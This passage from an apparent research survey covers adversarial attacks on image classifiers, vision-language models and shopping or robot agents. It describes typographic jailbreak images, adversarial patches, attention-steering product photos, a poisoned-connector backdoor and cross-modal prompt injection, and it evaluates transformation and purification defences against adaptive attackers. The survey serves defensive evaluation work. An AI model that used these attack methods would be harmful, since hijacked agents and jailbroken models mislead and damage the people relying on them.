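Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They proved the converse of the midpoint argument. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation smaller than r, because the perturbed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

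They then found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by about 54 levels at some pixel, while a budget of 8/255 requires a separation of only 16. In a collection of house-number photographs, the closest pair is about 24 levels apart after excluding three duplicate or very noisy images. So the midpoint argument doesn't imply any loss of accuracy on these images at the usual budget.

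Yang and colleagues blame training methods instead. An adversarially trained network got 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images right but only 83.5% of new ones, a much larger drop than for an ordinary network. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to a related method called TRADES raised both clean accuracy, from 85.6% to 86.4%, and accuracy under attack, from 46.6% to 49.0%, so it did not trade one for the other. They measured accuracy under attack with ten-step PGD, so the true robust accuracies may be lower, but the improvement on clean images doesn't depend on the attack.

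The theorem proves that a suitable classifier exists but doesn't show that anyone can train it. Applying the nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible image of each class, and distances measured in a finite collection may not hold for all future images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Later progress partly supports their view. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models' average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, and the gap to the best ordinary model of the time shrank from 25 points to under 14. Against ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10, but 17.5 on CIFAR-100. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to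 handle.

For sorting photographs into a few distinct classes, then, imperfect training is the more likely cause of most of the loss. The evidence doesn't extend to a model that has to answer any question about any picture. A user may ask such a model to read a pale watermark, and two scans that differ only in the watermark are much closer in pixel values than photographs of a dog and a lorry. Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to a classifier that sees the original image, so it doesn't cover a crude transformation such as a blur, which can bring two well-separated images close together before the model receives them.

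### Attacks that a stronger setting doesn't stop

So far, a stronger setting has at least weakened the attack, but this holds best for faint perturbations. Some attackers add visible content to the picture without limiting how much each pixel changes. A transformation then has much less difference to exploit between the attack and legitimate content.

A typographic attack is an instruction written in an image for the model to read and follow. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of black text on white, with letters 20 pixels high, and sent them to four vision-language models. They switched off the guardrails around the three commercial models. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with, as judged by GPT-4o.

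| Treatment of the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1 | 16.6 | 74.4 | 41.8 |
| Moderate blur (σ = 2) | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0 | 3.2 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| Heavy blur (σ = 5) | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Noise and moderate blur made little difference, but heavy blur reduced compliance on every model, probably because the models could no longer read the words. Unblurred letters only 6 pixels high had a similar effect, cutting compliance to 15.0% on Mistral and 1.2% on Claude.

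For attacks of this kind, a stronger setting mostly makes the model worse at reading. Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't test how well the models read harmless text through the same blur, but a blur affects instructions, prices and street signs alike, so a setting that hides the attacker's 20-pixel letters very probably hides other text of that size too. An attacker may also be able to write in larger letters, which would need a still wider blur. Even at the heaviest setting, two of the models complied with about a quarter of the requests.

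In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control robot arms from camera images and spoken-style instructions. The attacker places one printed patch where the camera can see it. A diffusion model makes the patch by starting from a partly noised ordinary picture and removing the noise in steps. After each step, the attack adjusts the result so that the robot tends towards a chosen action, such as freezing. The finished patch looks like a natural picture. The attack limits the patch's area but not how much each pixel inside it can change. In one set of simulated tasks, a patch covering 5% of the image made 99% of attempts fail.

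JPEG compression at quality 10 barely helped. The robot still failed 90% of its tasks with the OpenVLA model and 100% with π₀-FAST, compared with about 23% and 14% without a patch. Under bit-depth reduction and added noise, it failed 98–100%. Compression is good at erasing faint, fine detail, but the attack doesn't need to rely on such detail.

Compression that heavy might make the robot fail even without an attack, so failure rates alone could be misleading. Han and colleagues therefore also measured how often the robot's actions matched the attacker's chosen action. The match rate stayed close to its level without a defence, although it fell somewhat under the heaviest compression and the coarsest bit depth, mainly with OpenVLA. The attacker kept most of the control, and the strongest setting gave the defender little protection in return for its drawbacks.

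### Delay, false refusals and denial of service

A defence that only slightly reduces performance on clean inputs can still make a service hard to use by slowing it down. Lin and colleagues tested two versions of the same purifier on shop pages, and both reduced clean performance by 3.0 points. One took 45.6 seconds to produce each purified copy of a page, and the other took 1.05 seconds. Each decision used four copies, so an agent that makes the copies one after another would wait about three minutes per decision with the first version and four seconds with the second.

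In randomised smoothing, using more noisy copies of each image reduces refusals but slows prediction. Cohen and colleagues' system declines to answer if the leading class isn't far enough ahead in the vote among the copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and the system declined on 12% of ordinary images. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%, but each prediction would take 15 seconds at the same speed. Proving the guaranteed radius for one image took 110 seconds.

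Because attacks are rare in most services, even an accurate filter can refuse far more legitimate users than attackers. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of ordinary images will stop 90 attacks and refuse about 10,000 harmless images in a million uploads. A stricter filter might catch some of the ten attacks missed but refuse many more harmless images.

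An attacker can also exploit false refusals to mount a denial-of-service attack, which aims to stop legitimate users from getting service. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual version, which overloads a system so that responses slow down and costs rise. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes another, in which the attacker inserts adversarial text into a user's prompt template, or corrupts a safety filter's training data, so that the filter blocks the user's harmless requests as unsafe.

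Cohen and colleagues note a similar weakness in smoothing. The guarantee covers which answer is most common, but not how large its lead is. For an image with p_A = 90% at σ = 0.25, the two-class radius is 0.32. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 0.26 lowers p_A to about 60%. The correct answer is still ahead, as guaranteed, but with 100 copies the system needs at least 67 votes to answer, so the attacker will usually make it decline without changing the most common answer.

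The same problem should affect image defences that refuse when transformed copies of an image lead to different answers. An attacker who wants a refusal only has to make the answers differ, which is easier than making every copy produce the same chosen wrong answer. On a shared page, one product photograph could make every visitor's agent reject the whole page, including the rival products on it. A stricter threshold protects better against wrong answers but also makes this attack easier.

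### Choosing an operating point

The operating point is the strength setting the defender uses. To help choose it, the evaluator can plot robust accuracy under an adaptive attack against the performance lost on clean inputs, with one point for each setting and one for no defence. The attack must be adapted to each setting separately. The defender can then discard any setting that another beats on both measures.

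A setting can also be a poor choice if it falls below the straight line between two others on a plot of robust accuracy against clean accuracy. The defender could do at least as well by choosing randomly between those two for each image. The mixture's clean accuracy is the weighted average of theirs, and its robust accuracy is at least the weighted average of theirs, because the attacker has to find one perturbation that works against both. Measured robust accuracies are upper bounds, so the evaluator should attack the mixture as well before relying on it.

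How far to go along the remaining points depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Yang and colleagues observe that practical systems mostly receive natural inputs, which makes a loss on those inputs expensive. Let a be the share of requests that are attacks, C the clean cost, G the gain in robust accuracy, and k the harm of a successful attack relative to an ordinary mistake. The defence breaks even when

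(1 − a) · C = a · k · G

If a stronger setting lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 3 points and raises it on attacked inputs by 40, attacks would have to make up about 7% of requests for the setting to break even, assuming a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm, about one attack in 1,300 requests would be enough. Attackers can change how often they attack, so a defender shouldn't treat the attack rate, a, as fixed.

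When two different defences are compared, the one with the stronger setting may look better only because it gives up more clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues therefore use a purifier's loss of clean accuracy as the limit, and for each simpler transformation they choose the setting whose loss comes closest to that limit without exceeding it. In their grey-box test on shop pages, JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% accuracy and the purifier kept 85.0%, while JPEG lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy and the purifier lost only 3.0. No simple transformation within the purifier's limit kept more than 40.0%.

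Matching defences by their loss on clean inputs is only as reliable as the measurement of that loss. Lin and colleagues measured a loss of 3.0 points on 200 pages, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.5, and repeated the main comparisons on separate pages. The evaluator also has to fix the readout before matching, because voting over more draws can reduce a random defence's loss on clean inputs while adding delay. Ignoring the delay favours whichever defence runs the model most often, so setting a time limit as well makes the comparison fairer.

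Bunzel argues against merging clean and robust accuracy into a single score, since that hides which of the two has dropped. Similarly, Yang and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may barely change when a model fails on a rare class. If 2% of a service's images contain faint text and a defence makes all of it unreadable, clean accuracy drops by at most 2 points, yet the service no longer works for the people who send those images. A defender who expects such images should measure the drop in clean accuracy on them separately and set a limit for it before choosing the strength setting.

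## What adaptive attacks do to defended vision-language models and agents

Choosing a setting for a defence requires testing each candidate setting against an attack built for it, and most such tests have been on image classifiers. Vision-language models may behave differently because they read small print and answer open questions, and an agent built on one may act on a page that includes pictures from strangers. In 2026, four research groups defended such models with input transformations and attacked them using some knowledge of the defence.

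### Two attacks on shopping agents

A shopping page is a realistic test because any marketplace seller can upload a photograph to it. Lin and colleagues gave an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B a 960×540-pixel page with five products and asked it to pick a named one. Their attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent pick that product instead, and leaves the right product's photograph unchanged. The adaptive version of the attack works on the exact page the agent will see, and they ran it against most defences on 60 pages.

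*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) studied computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and respond with clicks and keystrokes. Its attack, PRAC, changes a product photograph by up to 8/255 so that the model's attention concentrates on it. The photograph covers 6.7% of the page, and the attack has to work in any of five positions, next to products the attacker has never seen. Seip and Hein tested 40 photographs on 25 pages each. Without an attack, the agents picked the attacker's product about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. With PRAC and no defence, agents built on four open models picked it 75–98% of the time.

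Lin and colleagues' attacker is closer to the worst case, and Seip and Hein's is closer to what a dishonest seller could do.

### JPEG compression loses much of its effect

An attack optimised through JPEG at quality 60 left Lin and colleagues' agent with 8.3% accuracy (5 of 60 pages). This is below the 20% expected from random choice because the attacker steers the agent towards one particular wrong product.

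Compression weakened PRAC more, and PRAC recovered less. The table shows how often the agent picked the attacker's product, in per cent, with JPEG at quality 75. For the last column, Seip and Hein optimised the photographs through a differentiable version of JPEG and then tested them with real JPEG.

| Model | No JPEG | JPEG, attack ignores it | JPEG, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3 | 21.6 | 53.3 |
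| GLM-4.6V | 82.5 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| EvoCUA | 75.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 |

The adapted attack recovered 29% of the lost success on average, from 17% on GLM-4.6V to 44% on Qwen3-VL. Seip and Hein call this a large part, which seems too strong, but they are right that JPEG is unreliable, because a seller gains a great deal when the agent buys its product 53% of the time instead of 20%. A better attack might recover more.

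JPEG did far worse in a third study, *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Developers often build a vision-language model by joining an image encoder to a language model with a small connector that translates between them. The study considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned connector. The researchers trained the connector so that one small region of its output makes the model reply with a fixed sentence. The attacker then perturbs an ordinary photograph until the connector's output falls in that region.

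The experiments tested three transformations on the model PandaGPT, with a perturbation budget of 32/255. The main evaluation used 3,000 inputs per setting. The utility metric was SPICE, which scores how well a caption captures the objects in a picture, their attributes and their relations. The undefended model scored about 0.185.

| Transformation | Change in caption score | Attack success, defence ignored | Attack success, attack adapted |
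|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | −0.006 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | −0.003 | 0.0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | −0.005 | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | −0.006 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Blur, σ = 1.0 | −0.011 | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Blur, σ = 1.5 | −0.014 | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| 6 bits per colour value | −0.007 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 bits | −0.005 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 bits | −0.004 | 0.0% | 99.0% |

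Six of these nine settings would have received a perfect score if tested only against the original attack. Blur had the worst trade-off. Widening it from 0.5 to 1.5 more than doubled the loss in caption quality, to nearly 8% of the undefended score, but lowered the adapted attack's success by only one percentage point. Lowering JPEG quality helped somewhat more. The small differences in caption score are probably noise, since JPEG appears to do less damage at quality 50 than at 75, and 4 bits less than 6. Captions also depend mostly on large objects, so these scores are a poor measure of how blur affects small print.

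Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. The connector was already poisoned, although ordinary PGD against an unpoisoned connector also produced the target sentence on 81.5% of images when there was no defence. The attacker's budget, 32/255, is also four times the usual 8/255. With 4 bits per colour value, the levels are 17 apart on the 0–255 scale, so an attacker who can change a value by 32 can move it at least one level in either direction. With a budget of 8, they could push most values across a boundary in only one direction.

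The budget may also explain much of the disagreement about JPEG. At quality 50, a budget of 8/255 can barely shift the highest-frequency coefficient by one rounding step, while 32/255 allows four times the shift. JPEG lost most of its protection at 32/255 and 64/255, and lost the least at 8/255. But PRAC also had to work on unseen pages, which is harder than attacking one known page, and nobody has varied the two factors separately.

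Lin and colleagues used their own pages to test Seip and Hein's JPEG and blur defences against two attacks. Under PRAC's attention attack at 8/255, the defended agent still chose correctly on 95.0–96.7% of pages. Under Lin and colleagues' own 64/255 perturbations, which they had hardened against generic web processing, it chose correctly on only 28.3–31.7%.

This hardening matters even when nobody has installed a defence. Lin and colleagues imitated a website that shrinks each photograph by half, compresses it at quality 75 and enlarges it. Unhardened perturbations hit their target on 41 of 60 pages before this processing and on 2 afterwards. Hardened ones hit theirs on 37 pages before and 31 after.

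The earlier example of JPEG at quality 20 showed that heavy compression can look stronger than it is when the attacker has prepared only for lighter compression. The effect was smaller at quality 10. On photographs containing text, with a budget of 8/255 and Lin and colleagues' differentiable JPEG, adding an attack hardened down to quality 10 lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 73.0%. Very heavy compression may therefore give some real protection at this budget, but no attack was optimised through that exact setting.

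### Changing the image more than the attacker may

Seip and Hein also measured how much each transformation changes the most affected pixel. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels. JPEG compression changed the most affected pixel by about 89 levels at quality 90 and about 101 at quality 75, and a blur with σ = 1.0 changed it by 167. Every transformation that stopped PRAC changed some pixel by far more than the attacker could.

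Undoing a perturbation of 8 levels requires changing each pixel by only 8 levels, if the defender knows where to make the changes. JPEG and blur are applied without that knowledge, so most of their largest changes fall on the picture itself. The largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of harm to the user, though, because a sharp edge is enough to make it large. Blur turns a black pixel beside a white one grey. The largest change also predicts protection poorly. Darkening the whole image by 15 levels changes pixels by nearly twice the attacker's limit, but Qwen3-VL still picked the attacker's product 89.3% of the time.

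A defender needs to know how much the agent's ordinary performance suffers, but Seip and Hein leave this open. Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest an answer for similar pages and the same model. JPEG lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points at quality 90 and 4.0 at quality 75, with 95% intervals of roughly 1 to 7 points.

### Noise survives only a limited attacker

Added noise can work very well in a grey-box test but much less well against an attacker who averages over random draws of the noise (EOT). In a grey-box test, noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 cut PRAC's success on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 20.6%, which is close to chance. Seip and Hein remark that noise is the only one of their four transformations that is random, so an attacker can't simply build it into the optimisation as they can with the others. Lin and colleagues averaged over only two draws per step, and accuracy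 behind noise of 16/255 fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

Malik and colleagues report a more favourable result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that uses the standard CLIP image encoder. They tested captioning and question answering on 500 images from each of six datasets, with budgets up to 8/255. Their strongest attack targets several reference answers in turn, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. It reduced the undefended model's average question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to zero. Adding noise recovered much of the performance, with little loss on clean images. The gain remained when the attack averaged over noise covering the same range as the defence.

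It did not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, so Malik and colleagues recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who averages over the right range already knows everything a white-box attacker may know about the randomness, so the earlier attack was probably too weak, just as ordinary EOT was too weak against the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

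Malik and colleagues' measurements of the model's internal features suggest why noise helps. They compared the features of each attacked image with those of its clean version, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71, so it undid part of the attack's effect. With a robustly trained encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise. Moderate noise also changed the features of clean images much less than those of attacked ones. An attacker who optimises through the noise can look for a perturbation whose effect on the features is harder for noise to undo.

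### Purification keeps more, at a price

Lin and colleagues focused on diffusion purification. Their main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, uses a noise level of 0.4 in the region the agent's model attends to most and 0.2 elsewhere. They cut its denoising steps from 200 to four and called the result DC-4. A stronger version, DC-4⁺, raises the noise level outside that region to 0.3. The table compares these with a purifier that uses one level everywhere, two that estimate the level from the image, and the simpler transformations.

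| Defence | Clean cost, points | Attacked pages | Accuracy, defence ignored | Accuracy, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purifier, level 0.2 everywhere | 4.0 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4⁺ | 5.3 | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI (estimates the level) | 2.5 | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
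| DiffCAP (estimates the level) | 1.0 | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

DC-4 lost 30 points to the adapted attack but still protected far more pages than JPEG or noise, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. The stronger version of DC-4 lost another 2.3 points of clean accuracy. It was 23.3 points better than the weaker version against the adapted attack but only 1.7 points better against an attacker who ignores the defence, so it would hardly have seemed worth using if only the second attacker had been tested.

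By the break-even rule, the stronger version is worth using once attacks reach about 9% of requests. If a hijacked purchase does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one request in 1,000. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 60 pages. The 95% intervals are 45–70% for DC-4 and about 71–90% for DC-4⁺.

Most of the protection came from the overall amount of noise. Estimating the noise level from the image did not help, because a visible, smooth perturbation looks like ordinary picture content. SSNI raised its estimate on such photographs by only about 1%. Choosing where to add more noise made little difference either. When Lin and colleagues removed DC-4's attention mask, accuracy in the grey-box test fell by 3.3 points, which is within sampling error.

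Lin and colleagues' adaptive attack avoided weaknesses common in earlier attacks on purifiers. They computed exact gradients through every denoising step, used BPDA only for JPEG, and scored the finished perturbations on fresh noise. Rescoring the three main purifiers with 32 noise draws changed their accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

Their convergence check is less reassuring. On 20 pages, they extended the attack from 60 steps to 180 and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% for DC-4 and from 95.0% to 80.0% for the purifier with one level everywhere. The second drop suggests the 50.8% in the table is too high. The small drop for DC-4 is weak evidence of convergence, because the check started from 97.5%, far above the 57.5% in the main test, and so mostly covered cases where the attack had barely worked.

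To check for gradient masking, Lin and colleagues raised the attack budget on ten pages. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. Accuracy shouldn't rise with the budget, but the five-point rise at 24/255 is only half a page in this test. The fall at 128/255 shows that the gradients carry useful information, at least for large changes. Accuracy needn't fall to 20%, the level of guessing, because the attacker can't alter the right product's photograph. Lin and colleagues ran both checks on DC-4 and on the purifier with one level everywhere. An independent attack is most needed on DC-4⁺, whose 80.8% is the best result in the table.

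Seip and Hein dismissed purification for interactive agents because of the delay it would add at every step. DC-4 adds about four seconds per decision on H100 graphics cards, which weakens that objection but doesn't remove it. An agent that reads 30 screens to finish a task would spend an extra two minutes purifying them. SSNI needs about 12 seconds for each purified copy and DiffCAP about half a second, but neither protected the agent well.

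### Resizing destroys small text

Purifiers can reduce clean accuracy much more than the results on shop pages suggest. Lin and colleagues' diffusion model works on images of 256×256 pixels, and the usual way to run Divide-and-Conquer is to shrink the input to that size. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, this lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, while running DC-4 at full resolution on overlapping tiles lowered it by 4.0. On a second set of 1,000 questions, the drops were 41.5 and 5.9 points. The older model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a larger drop of 58.8 points with the shrunken version.

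Shrinking the input lowered accuracy on shop pages by 16.5 points. Reducing a 960×540 page to 256×256 keeps about one pixel in eight, and a product photograph shrinks from 176 pixels wide to 47. Shrinking gave no extra protection in the grey-box test, where the shrunken version kept 79.2% accuracy and the full-resolution version kept 87.5%.

Purification lowered TextVQA accuracy by only 4.0 points when Lin and colleagues purified each photograph 20 times and took the most common answer. With a single copy, accuracy fell by 10.8 points on average. Each copy took 1.41 seconds, so 20 copies take 28 seconds if the service makes them one after another. A service that can make only one copy should therefore expect to lose about 11 points on similar questions. The original 200-step purifier lowered accuracy by about as much per copy and took 64 seconds.

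Purifying only part of an image does little to save accuracy, because the part most vulnerable to attack is also the part where purification reduces clean accuracy. An attack restricted to the letters in a photograph succeeded on 25 of 50 images, while one restricted to an equal area elsewhere succeeded on 1 of 21. On shop pages, purifying only the product photographs reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page.

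Lin and colleagues ran their adaptive attack only on shop pages. On TextVQA at 8/255, DC-4 kept 87.6% accuracy on photographs whose questions the undefended model had answered well, compared with 22.8% without a defence, but that attacker knew nothing about the purifier. It is still unclear how well purified text survives an attacker who knows about it.

### Training a robust encoder instead

Developers who can retrain the model can instead replace its image encoder with one trained to resist attacks. Malik and colleagues tried several such encoders in LLaVA. FARE and Sim-CLIP adapt the ordinary CLIP encoder but keep its output close to the original, so that it still fits existing models. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on web-scale image-text pairs, and Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to work with it. In another version, they also trained LLaVA's language part on attacked images.

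The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question datasets under their strongest attack at 8/255. CIDEr, the caption score, measures agreement with human captions, and higher is better. Answer accuracy is in per cent.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
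| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, language part also trained | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L did better than FARE both with and without an attack, so robustness does not require the loss of performance on clean images seen in the weaker encoders. The robust ImageNet classifier did badly because it had been trained to classify photographs, without any text. Malik and colleagues conclude that the scale of the training and its use of language both matter.

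Adversarial training of the language part worked only with an encoder that was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and did not make the model any more robust to attack.

Accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, fell more than average accuracy did. On clean images, the ordinary model scored 42.9%, AdvXLCLIP-L 39.0%, its further-trained version 36.3%, and FARE 31.0%. Under attack, even the better encoders, the two AdvXLCLIP-L versions, scored only 16.4% and 18.4%.

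Robust encoders have two advantages over transformations. They add no purification step at run time, and they have no non-differentiable or random step for an evaluator to mishandle. Their scores still depend on the attack. AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score was 64.1 under a simpler attack and 41.6 under the stronger one.

We can't tell from these results whether a robust encoder is better than DC-4⁺, because the attacks differ. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the attacker controls the whole image and succeeds by spoiling the answer, whereas in the shop the attacker controls one photograph and has to attract the agent to it. A fair comparison would test both defences on the same agent and attack each one directly. The two defences could also work together, although adding noise to a robustly trained LLaVA brought only modest further gains.

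### From open models to commercial products

The ranking of the transformations is more likely to carry over to other models than the exact figures. Blur and bit-depth reduction lost almost all their protection once the attacker accounted for them. JPEG lost most of its protection against large perturbations and less against PRAC. Noise lost most of its protection in the shop, and purification kept the most. In a grey-box test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC-4 again came out well ahead, with 78.3% accuracy against at most 28.3% for the simple transformations that reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the adaptive attack on that model.

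An attacker can often prepare a perturbation on an open model and use it against a service that runs an adapted version, without access to that version. Seip and Hein built perturbations on Qwen3-VL and tried them on three models that other developers had derived from it. Two picked the attacker's product 93–94% of the time, about as often as the original, and the third, Cosmos-Reason2, did so 58% of the time. Model size may also matter, since PRAC succeeded 93.3% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 71.5% on the 32-billion-parameter version.

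Seip and Hein found that their attacks transferred poorly to closed models. They optimised photographs against three open models at once, then tested them on two small commercial models without an input transformation. Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite picked the attacker's product 25.0% of the time, up from 21.0% without an attack, and GPT-5.4-nano picked it 17.9% of the time, down from 20.9%. These results don't show that the closed models are robust, because they cover only these perturbations. Liu and colleagues had much more success against other closed models by using the models' replies to guide the attack.

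## What an evaluation of a multimodal model should report

Researchers disagree about how well JPEG compression protects vision-language models, partly because they have used different budgets, let the attacker alter different parts of the image and counted success differently. Readers can allow for these differences only if evaluators report them. Most of the items below would have prevented a mistake that made some defence look stronger than it was.

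| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knows, in one sentence | Reading a grey-box result as protection against an informed attacker |
| The budget for each modality, and which parts of the input the attacker controls | Comparing 8/255 across a whole image with 64/255 in one photograph |
| Every processing step from upload to model, with the original resolution | Overlooking the model's own resizing, which an attacker can exploit |
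| The strength setting, and how the defender chose it | Picking the best setting after seeing a fixed attack |
| The attack's gradient method, steps, draws per step and restarts | Mistaking an attack that stopped early for a strong defence |
| The results of diagnostic checks, including failed ones | Overlooking masked gradients |
| The readout | Attacking a single run when users get a majority vote |
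| Results without the defence, with an attack that ignores it and with an adaptive attack | Crediting the defence with the model's own robustness or the attacker's ignorance |
| Clean cost, with a separate figure for tasks that need fine detail | Hiding unreadable small print behind a good average |
| Delay and false refusals, including the slowest cases | Calling a defence cheap because it is fast on most inputs |
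| Sample size, intervals, and which data the evaluator used for tuning | Treating one or two images as a real difference, or testing on the tuning data |

Evaluators should state in a sentence what the attacker knows, because researchers use labels such as "black-box" for very different attackers. For example, they could write "The attacker knows the model's weights, the JPEG step and its quality setting, but cannot change the user's question." A list of well-known attacks is not a substitute for this statement. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture, so a test built from such works will mostly cover attackers with limited access. Those attacks also were not designed for defences that came later.

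Jain and colleagues give each modality i in a multimodal attack its own perturbation δᵢ and limit εᵢ, so an evaluator should report every limit, including those set to zero. For example, *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack that changes the image by up to 16/255 and adds 20 tokens of text. Reporting only the image limit would make that attack look weaker than it is.

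Sample size matters most when a defence looks perfect. If no attack succeeds on any of n independent inputs, the 95% interval for the true success rate still extends to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). This upper limit is about 3.6% for 100 inputs and 0.4% for 1,000.

### Scoring free-form answers

A vision-language model can describe a picture correctly in many different ways, so evaluators often use another model to judge its replies. The judge's mistakes then affect the result. Suppose the judge recognises a share t of successful attacks and wrongly flags a share f of failed ones. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

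q = t·p + f·(1 − p)

An evaluator should report the judge's rates of false alarms and misses separately. Evaluators often report only how often the judge agrees with people, which doesn't determine t or f. Yeon and colleagues checked 100 replies by hand and agreed with their automated scoring on 96. Suppose the scoring had marked eight of those replies as harmful. The number of harmful replies would be four if all four disagreements were false alarms, but 12 if they were all misses. The evaluator should measure both error rates on replies from the defended system under attack, because a judge that is accurate on fluent text may misclassify the garbled replies that a strong transformation can cause.

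A defence can lower the attack success rate just by garbling the model's replies, because garbled replies rarely achieve the attacker's goal. The evaluator should therefore report how often the model answered correctly, how often the attacker succeeded, and how often neither happened.

Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a success rate. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* reports both for its attack, CrossMPI. In one test without a defence, the replies' average similarity to the attacker's target text was 37.6 out of 100, and the attack succeeded 94% of the time. In a test with a defence, on another model and dataset, the average similarity was 37.4, but the attack never succeeded.

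The strictness of the success criterion also matters. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) attacked an image encoder that several applications might share, using a budget of 32/255. Their exact criterion for classification required the attacker's class to rank first out of 1,000. Their relaxed criterion for captions required that class only to be among the ten closest to the caption. On 350 photographs, the attack succeeded every time for classification, but only 57.4% of the time for one captioning model under the relaxed criterion. The captions of unaltered photographs met the relaxed criterion by chance 2.0% of the time.

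An evaluator should fix the success criterion before running the attack and report how often clean inputs meet it. Where a relaxed criterion is useful, the evaluator should also report the result under the exact one. Sawai and Zhou's results also show that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another, even when both use the same encoder.

### Attacks that change the question or the action

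CrossMPI changes only the image, but this changes how the model treats the user's text. In one experiment, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the altered picture makes the model answer as if it had been shown a sheep and asked to name the animal. The attack adjusts the pixels until the model's internal states resemble those produced by the attacker's own question and picture. It targets the middle layers, where the model combines information from the image and the text.

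On models that the attacker had no access to, CrossMPI succeeded 66.4% of the time on average. This figure is somewhat high because it uses the open model that produced the best attack on each target, and a real attacker might not know which one to choose. Testing only captions could miss this kind of attack, so the evaluator should also check that the model still answers the user's question.

Attackers can also switch to a modality that the defence doesn't cover. JPEG compression doesn't protect against a malicious text prompt or an altered sound recording. Reporting results separately for each modality would reveal such gaps, and so would testing an attack that uses image and text together.

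For an agent, a single wrong action can matter more than average accuracy. If each screen has an independent 1% chance of redirecting the agent, it has a 26% chance of being redirected at least once in a 30-screen task. The consequences also vary, since an agent can easily leave the wrong product page but may not be able to reverse a payment. The main result should therefore be the share of whole tasks in which the agent did something harmful, with irreversible actions counted separately. The evaluator should also state how many attempts the attacker had.

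Results from captioning or question answering may not carry over to agents. *The Perception Gap*, a survey of agents that operate computers, compares nine published defences for vision-language models with seven families of attack. It finds that the defences lose much of their effect in agents, because the inputs and the attackers differ from those in the original tests. None of the nine fully deals with malicious text in images or with deceptive buttons and windows.

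### Four recent papers against the list

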